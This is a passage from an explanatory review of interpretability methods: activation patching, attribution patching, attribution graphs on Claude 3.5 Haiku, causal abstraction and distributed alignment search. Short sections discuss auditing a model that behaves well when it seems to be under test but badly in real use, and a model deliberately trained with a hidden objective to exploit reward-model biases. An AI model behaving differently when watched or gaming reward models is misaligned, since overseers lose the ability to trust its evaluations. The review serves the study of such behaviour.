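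This suggests that noise damages the model's mechanisms as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems, replacement gave the sharper peak.

Replacement reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find the parts of a model that distinguish the two leaders, but not any part that detects that the answer should be a country, since both prompts call for one.

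The results also depend on how success is measured. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Both guides therefore generally recommend the logit difference, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". In the factual prompts with replaced subjects, the effects at the last subject token were 4.3 times those at the middle subject tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured logit difference. Measuring probability can also hide heads that push towards the wrong answer. If the corrupted prompt already gives "Mary" a probability of 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. However, a patch can improve the logit difference merely by lowering the wrong answer's logit, so the two logits should also be examined separately.

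Researchers can patch anything from a whole residual-stream vector to a single neuron or sparse autoencoder feature. They can also patch several layers together, as Meng and colleagues did with MLPs, but the result then measures the layers' combined effect. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, this combined effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

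### Restoring is not the reverse of removing

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run, a method called denoising. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, even in a circuit with only two components. In the table, 1 means that a component has its clean activation, or that the model answers correctly.

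| Component A | Component B | Answer if either is enough | Answer if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either component, A or B, is enough to produce the answer, corrupting A while B is intact changes nothing. A researcher who only removed components one at a time would therefore miss both, even though restoring A when both are corrupted brings the answer back completely. If both components are needed, corrupting A destroys the answer, but restoring A alone has no effect, so a researcher who only restored components one at a time would miss both.

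Real models contain both arrangements. Two heads that do the same job resemble the first, and a head that relies on an earlier head's output resembles the second. Most cases are a matter of degree. Writing $Y_{AB}$ for the output in each row, the effect of removing A minus the effect of restoring it is

$$(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

This interaction is −1 when either component is enough and +1 when both are needed. It is zero when their contributions simply add.

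In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the same quantity in language models, with A as one attention head and B as everything that bypasses it. They ranked the heads by each kind of patching and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the "John and Mary" task with all the names replaced, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

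Ranking heads by the effect of either restoring or removing them missed part of the circuit. Restoring one name mover raised the logit difference by 2.6, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.3. Removing the heads that detect the repeated name had a larger effect than restoring them, which did almost nothing because the corrupted prompt contained no repeated name for them to detect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also studied models compiled from hand-written programs, which researchers use to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was zero, so a method can do well on them without having to handle interactions.

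### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the circuit for the "John and Mary" task, reported an extreme case of redundancy in which backup name movers copy the right name only when the regular name movers are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on another form of this self-repair, in which the backup replaced about 70 percent of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3, so the component would look less important than it is, though probably not irrelevant.

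When Vaidvanathan and colleagues later disabled the name movers, the effect of one backup head grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected. But three other heads labeled as backups had about the same effect either way, so they seem to be ordinary contributors.

Corrupting more heads can do less damage. Corrupting all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while corrupting only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The remaining heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and push the output towards the wrong name when it is corrupted. One could not have predicted this from the scores for individual heads.

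### Following a path

Patching a component normally affects everything after it, so the result doesn't show whether the component influences the output directly or through another component. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to separate these effects. Path patching changes the output of an earlier component only as one later component receives it, while all other components still receive the original output. If an early head affects the answer only through a later head, patching the path through the later head will change the answer, but patching the early head's direct path to the output will not.

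*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search for such connections. Its algorithm starts at the output, patches each incoming connection to test which ones matter, and then repeats this for the components those connections come from.

A map of a circuit assumes that its measurements still hold when other parts change. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference, would it still add 0.5 after a change to an earlier head? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one place at a time may not answer this. Summarise the earlier head's output by a number $a$, with clean value $a_0$, and the later head's output by $b$, and suppose the later head computes $b = ma + c$. Patching the earlier head produces only states on the line $b = ma + c$. Patching the later head produces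 only states where $a = a_0$. The expression

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero in all of these states. Two explanations of the circuit that differ by a multiple of it will fit every single-head measurement equally well, yet disagree about what happens when both heads change.

In this idealised case, single-site patching cannot detect 30 percent of the dimensions in the space of cubic explanations with two components, and 71 percent with five. In 185 runs on three real models, Kadu and colleagues never found that single-site patching missed this kind of difference completely. But in 171 of those runs, patching both sites together made the difference's mean square more than ten times as large.

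The remedy is to measure the later head's effect twice, once with the earlier head clean and once with it changed. In a test of one connection in the "John and Mary" circuit, changing an S-inhibition head changed a name mover's effect by only 2.6 percent of its typical size in the median run. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. It is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found, because they changed the whole prompt, whereas this test changed a single earlier head.

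### Gradients as a shortcut

Every patch needs its own run of the model. For a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion places to patch a neuron in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $h$ is a clean activation, $h'$ the corrupted one and $M$ the measure of the output, the estimate is

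$$\hat\Delta = (h' - h)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}.$$

The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in $h$, and the formula assumes that the effect of a large change is proportional. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. Researchers can then check the highest-scoring components by patching them directly.

The estimate fails badly where the network is far from linear. Suppose an attention weight equals $\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the squashing function that a probe uses, and corruption moves $s$ from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope of $\sigma$ at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.02. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

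They also found components that attribution patching missed because two effects nearly cancelled. If a component's direct effect is 1.0 and its effect through later layers is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the second effect by 10 percent reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To break up the cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through one layer to zero.

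Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a more general correction. With $\delta = h' - h$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}.$$

The middle term depends on the entire network after the patch. Its curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. The ratio of the middle term to $\hat\Delta$ shows which estimates are unreliable, and adding the term corrects them. On Llama 3.1 8B, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent.

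Relevance patching, or RelP, instead replaces the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = (h' - h)^{\top} \rho,$$

where the coefficients $\rho$ come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The backward pass treats some quantities as constants even though they depend on the input, including attention weights and the scaling factor in normalisation layers. For an activation function of the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, it holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed. The coefficient is then the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, which is less sensitive to local bends in the curve than the slope at that point.

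RelP needs no more compute than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on the "John and Mary" task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Users also have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and RelP has every limitation of the patching experiment it approximates. For example, even a perfect estimate of a noising effect would miss a component that has a backup.

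### What a positive or null result licenses

In tests where the right answer is known, patching does find the components that matter. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) measured this in small transformers with planted components responsible for a behaviour. Scores reflect the overlap between the chosen and true sets of components, where 1 is a perfect match. In a test where activation size was a misleading guide, patching scored 0.80 and choosing the largest activations scored 0.48.

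Suppose a model behaves well on a prompt that looks like a safety test but badly on a similar prompt that looks like real use. If an auditor copies one activation from the first run into the second and the model then behaves well, that activation carries enough of the difference between the prompts to change the behaviour, at least when the rest of the model is in the state produced by the second prompt. This doesn't show that the activation represents being tested, because the prompts may also differ in tone or format. It also doesn't show that the patched layer computed the information, which may have come from an earlier layer. Patching just one direction within the activation is a narrower intervention, but it can change the behaviour through pathways that the model does not normally use.

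Copying the activation from the second prompt's run into the first's tests whether the good behaviour on the first prompt depends on the original activation. If the behaviour disappears, that activation was necessary in that run, although the patch may have removed the behaviour only by disrupting something else.

A null result supports weaker conclusions than a positive one, because the component may still matter. Removing it may change nothing because another component takes over, and restoring it may change nothing because it works only in combination with others. In either case, it might matter for something that the two prompts have in common. An auditor can narrow these possibilities by patching in both directions, patching components in groups, and using several pairs of prompts. After a search with attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the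 low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effects are likely to be.

Patching also needs one prompt that triggers the behaviour and another that does not, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective may not have a triggering prompt.

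## Attribution graphs: tracing a computation across layers

An attribution graph estimates, for one prompt and one output token, how strongly each active feature influenced later features and that token. Activation patching can show that a place in the network matters, but it doesn't show how the model got from the prompt to the answer, and it needs activations from a second run. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the attribution graph method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

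### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one place in the network, but not the step that produced it. A nonlinear MLP separates the features in successive layers, so one feature's influence depends on all the others. A transcoder avoids this problem by converting the MLP's input into a few active features and predicting the MLP's output from them.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x_\ell$ for the residual stream that layer $\ell$ reads, the features $a_\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y_\ell$ are

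$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a_k.$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared error of $\hat y_\ell$, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Graphs are shorter when each feature can write to many layers, because models often amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original model builds up the answer step by step.

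The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. A replacement model uses a CLT's predictions in place of every MLP. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same top next-token prediction as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. This match rate is impressive for a model with no MLPs, but not high enough for the replacement to explain a particular answer.

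### One prompt as a graph

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the scaling factors in its normalisation layers, and hold these fixed. They also add the CLT's error at each layer and token back in as a constant. The local replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

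Fixing the attention weights makes the influence of one feature on another linear, because the rest of what a head does is adding vectors and multiplying them by fixed matrices. The direct influence of a source $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route between them through the residual stream and attention heads that does not pass through another feature. The total input to $t$, before its threshold, is the sum of these influences. Suppose a Dallas feature is active at strength 2 and has a weight of 1.5 to a Texas feature. It contributes 3. If another feature contributes 1 and an error contributes 0.5, the Texas feature receives 4.5, and two thirds of that came from Dallas.

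The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, because nobody knows what produced them.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $N$, they measure the influence of each node on every other along all paths by

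$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

If Dallas supplies two thirds of the input to Texas, Texas supplies half of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", and that feature supplies 60 percent of the input to the output "Austin", the path from Dallas to the output has a strength of $0.67 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 0.2$. The researchers by default keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes but can still leave hundreds.

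Finally, the researchers group related features by hand into supernodes. A supernode might contain three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The grouping is partly subjective, but some grouping is hard to avoid because CLTs split features, as sparse autoencoders do. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate much of the grouping.

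### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state and then its capital, or have memorised that the two cities go together. The attribution graph contained both routes. Dallas features fed into Texas features, and features for the word "capital" fed into a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group both fed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

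After settling the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group instead, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

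For the main test, the researchers made a second graph from a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, because the prompt still named Dallas. Haiku must be able to combine a state represented partway through the network with the request for a capital. However, the swap doesn't show how much the direct route contributed to the original answer. Some of the other swaps had to be stronger, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

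The two-step circuit does not seem unique to Haiku. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that circuits for multi-step questions look similar in Gemma-2 2B, a far smaller open model. Arora and colleagues also found a group of Texas-related neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. They had expected it to choose only when it reached the end of the line. Haiku continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. These features received input from features for the sound at the end of "grab it".

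The researchers suppressed both word features and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, trying each token position in turn. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also made a graph for the word "like", in which the rabbit features fed into features that are active before comparisons. When they suppressed the rabbit features, Haiku changed its wording so that the line could end in "habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

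The last result might mean only that the injected feature makes a word more likely wherever that word fits. The change in the earlier wording is better evidence of planning, because the model adjusted the line to lead up to its ending. Still, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

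Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the words before it. They studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using a separate transcoder for each layer. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-weight model did this reliably. Its graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model produced the article, and deleting such features made "an" less likely.

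Couplets gave weaker results. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while the best model rhymed about 60 percent of the time without intervention. But the words that the steered model wrote before the new rhyme did not make it more likely, since the model produced that rhyme just as often when the researchers gave it the original words instead.

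An outside study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), intervened at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and found even less effect on the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a rhyme word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but had no clear effect on the rhyme. Jacopin could not compute attribution graphs for the CLTs for these models and had selected features by the words they promote, so the features may have been the wrong ones. Another test used no features and instead copied the whole residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the patch.

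Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku result generalises, not a refutation of it, since Haiku is far larger. Size may not be the only factor. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature for words rhyming with "night" also fires at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, where steering can change the rhyme, but a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not fire there. A feature firing at the line break shows only that information about the rhyme is present. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a causally active planning site only if replacing its activation with one from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output.

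### Open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make their own graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library that computes and displays graphs and lets users test them by changing features. The library can also be used through Neuronpedia's website. Two Anthropic fellows developed it with mentors from the original team, and Hanna and Ameisen's study came from the same programme, so neither is fully independent. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a separate open library that also supports training CLTs.

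Training the CLT takes the most computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. After that, when the method works, a trained user can often get the overall picture of a graph in one or two hours.

Others have adapted the method to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in the shape of a graph that might reveal a faulty reasoning step, without anyone having to interpret the whole circuit.

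### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They write that even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

Errors are one reason. Ameisen and colleagues report scores for a graph of why the 18-layer model predicts "telephone" after "Examiner interviews are available via". Features and tokens supplied 80 percent of the inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance. But only 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the other 39 percent began at error nodes. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

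Better training has helped only a little. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open CLT for Qwen3-8B that divides a fixed total of active features among the layers as needed. It left 27.1 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6 percent when every layer had the same number. In the hardest middle layers, an equal split left more than 40 percent unexplained, and the new method reduced this by less than two percentage points. These losses matter because middle layers tend to hold the more abstract features, which an auditor would most want to see.

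A larger gap is that a graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to those tokens. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" came earlier in the text. It omits the interesting step, which is finding the name that followed "Aunt" last time. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the letter "B" to the marker beside that answer but did not show how the model identified the correct date.

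Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the result to the graph. An attention weight depends on both the position that attends and the position it attends to, so its explanation involves pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplifies the model, training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. After this training, about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions accounted for 90 percent of the influence. This approach has a drawback for audits, because the simplified model is no longer the one people use.

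Graphs also show only active features, but an explanation may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default until features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, researchers need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, which do not appear in the graph because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they again needed a second prompt.

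### Testing the links

To measure how far the local replacement model differs from the original, Ameisen and colleagues deleted features one at a time on 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence estimated from the graphs. They also made the same small changes to the replacement and the 18-layer original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

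Some intervention tests are also easier to pass than they look. Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting the answer. If researchers suppress A while holding attention fixed, B is almost certain to fall, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. They learn more from whether C and the answer then change as predicted. The published tests are also coarse, since they usually change whole groups of features and report the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The change in Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is more convincing than the changes in its features, because it doesn't depend on the replacement model's description.

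One of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs traces an answer from a model with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are systems that score answers during training. These biases included a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases promoted this answer only weakly. Features for herbs and other ordinary cooking topics promoted it more strongly, perhaps because training had also given the model a habit of mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

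This is good evidence that the bias features contributed to that one word, but it does not show that the same mechanism explains the model's other answers. The researchers also already knew what they were looking for. A hidden objective may influence a whole conversation without any one token revealing it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing from a direction that represents a broader action, such as refusing, but note that few researchers have tried this.

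Lindsey and colleagues think attribution graphs may sometimes catch a problem in a safety audit, but would very likely miss the computation that mattered. If the method found nothing, they would lower their estimate of the danger only slightly.

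## When an intervention justifies a causal explanation

The intervention that changed Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" suggests that the model finds a state and then its capital, but a single successful intervention is compatible with many algorithms. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a simple algorithm describes a network when interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

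### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network computes $x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. To test this, researchers run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at $L$ with the one from a source input, (4, 5, 6). This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an algorithm to predict the result. In the algorithm, the intermediate sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. The output would instead be 9 if $L$ held only $x$, 15 if it held the whole sum, and 6 if the network did not use $L$.

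An output of 12 would still not confirm the hypothesis, because a network that stored $y + z$ at $L$ would also output 1 + 11 = 12. The source (4, 7, 9) would distinguish the two, because the output would be 14 if $L$ stored $x + y$ and 17 if it stored $y + z$. Researchers therefore repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general condition. In simplified notation, with $N$ for the network and $A$ for the algorithm, it is

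$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention $i$ on the network into one on the algorithm. For every intervention that has a translation, running the network under $i$ and applying $\tau$ to its states must give the same result as running the algorithm under $\omega(i)$.

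Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. *PLOT* (2026) points out that a high IIA supports the match between network and algorithm on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction.

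### Learning which subspace to swap

A variable may not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

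The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, an algorithm that stores the two inputs separately should output "true" once its first variable is swapped. But swapping $h_1$ gives the activation (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If researchers instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, they get (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

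Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source activations, it replaces $h_b$ with

$$h_b + R^{\top}(Rh_s - Rh_b),$$

where the rows of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay frozen. Researchers choose $k$ by hand, although a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace too.

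Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the 16-neuron first layer, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a subspace for each check and reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. A search through groups of neurons reached 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

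Even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what the subspace contains. In a second experiment, a version of the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with an IIA of 100 percent. But the researchers could split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The model may therefore not have computed the relation by that point, since later layers could compute it from the words. In the first experiment, the subspaces for matching pairs did not split this way, which is better evidence that the network had computed the relation itself.

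### Explanations that fit only some inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the three-number problem on GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to add numbers from 1 to 10. The model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, every partial sum was a partly accurate description, and $x + y$ was the most accurate. They suggest this is because the model has access to $x$ but not $z$ when it processes $y$.

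The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer, even the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. If a swap transfers all the relevant information about the source input, the model outputs the source's answer. A hypothesis can therefore score very well while specifying little about the intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many inputs an explanation covers and how accurate it is on them. They combine several algorithms so that the explanation can use different algorithms for different inputs.

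*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the inputs into those where an explanation holds and those where it fails. This is more useful to an auditor than an average IIA, because an explanation with an IIA of 90 percent could still fail completely on one unusual kind of prompt, and a hidden behaviour might appear only there.

### Standards for circuits

A circuit is a claim about which components matter, so it needs somewhat different tests. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested its circuit for the "John and Mary" task against three standards. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the same measure when only the components in circuit $C$ work normally.

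- **Faithfulness** requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, $F(C \setminus K)$ should be close to $F(M \setminus K)$.
- **Minimality** requires every component $v$ to matter in some condition. There must be a set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the circuit's score substantially.

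If either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing only A is faithful but incomplete, because the full model still answers through B when A is removed. A circuit containing both is complete and also minimal, because removing A matters once B is gone. Completeness is hard to verify. The 26 heads of the "John and Mary" circuit have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only some of them.

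### A swap through a dormant pathway

DAS searches for any direction that produces the right output, which can lead it to a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that returns its input $x$ unchanged:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on the input 1, but replace the activation's component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value from the input 5. This direction combines the disconnected and dormant neurons. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same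 as for the input 5, although the third neuron still holds 1.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the layer-8 MLP for which of the two names comes first in the "John and Mary" task. Swapping activations along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. Swapping the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, strengthened the preference by 8 percent. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent.

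A direction in the residual stream did much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. Without the direction's disconnected part, the reduction was 127.5 percent.

The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact can succeed at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, like those ROME makes. An edit could therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

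In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too. They apply the removal test to the toy network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without the neuron's disconnected part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the neuron.

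That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the figure becomes 5 and the third neuron passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because removing the disconnected part of either one leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1). The toy network is too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the network's distinction between real and dormant directions artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange their roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components.

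Wu and colleagues also object that swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually carry the same signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Neither argument resolves the discrepancy between the results for the direction and for the whole MLP. The swap shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that the MLP supplies this signal in a normal run.

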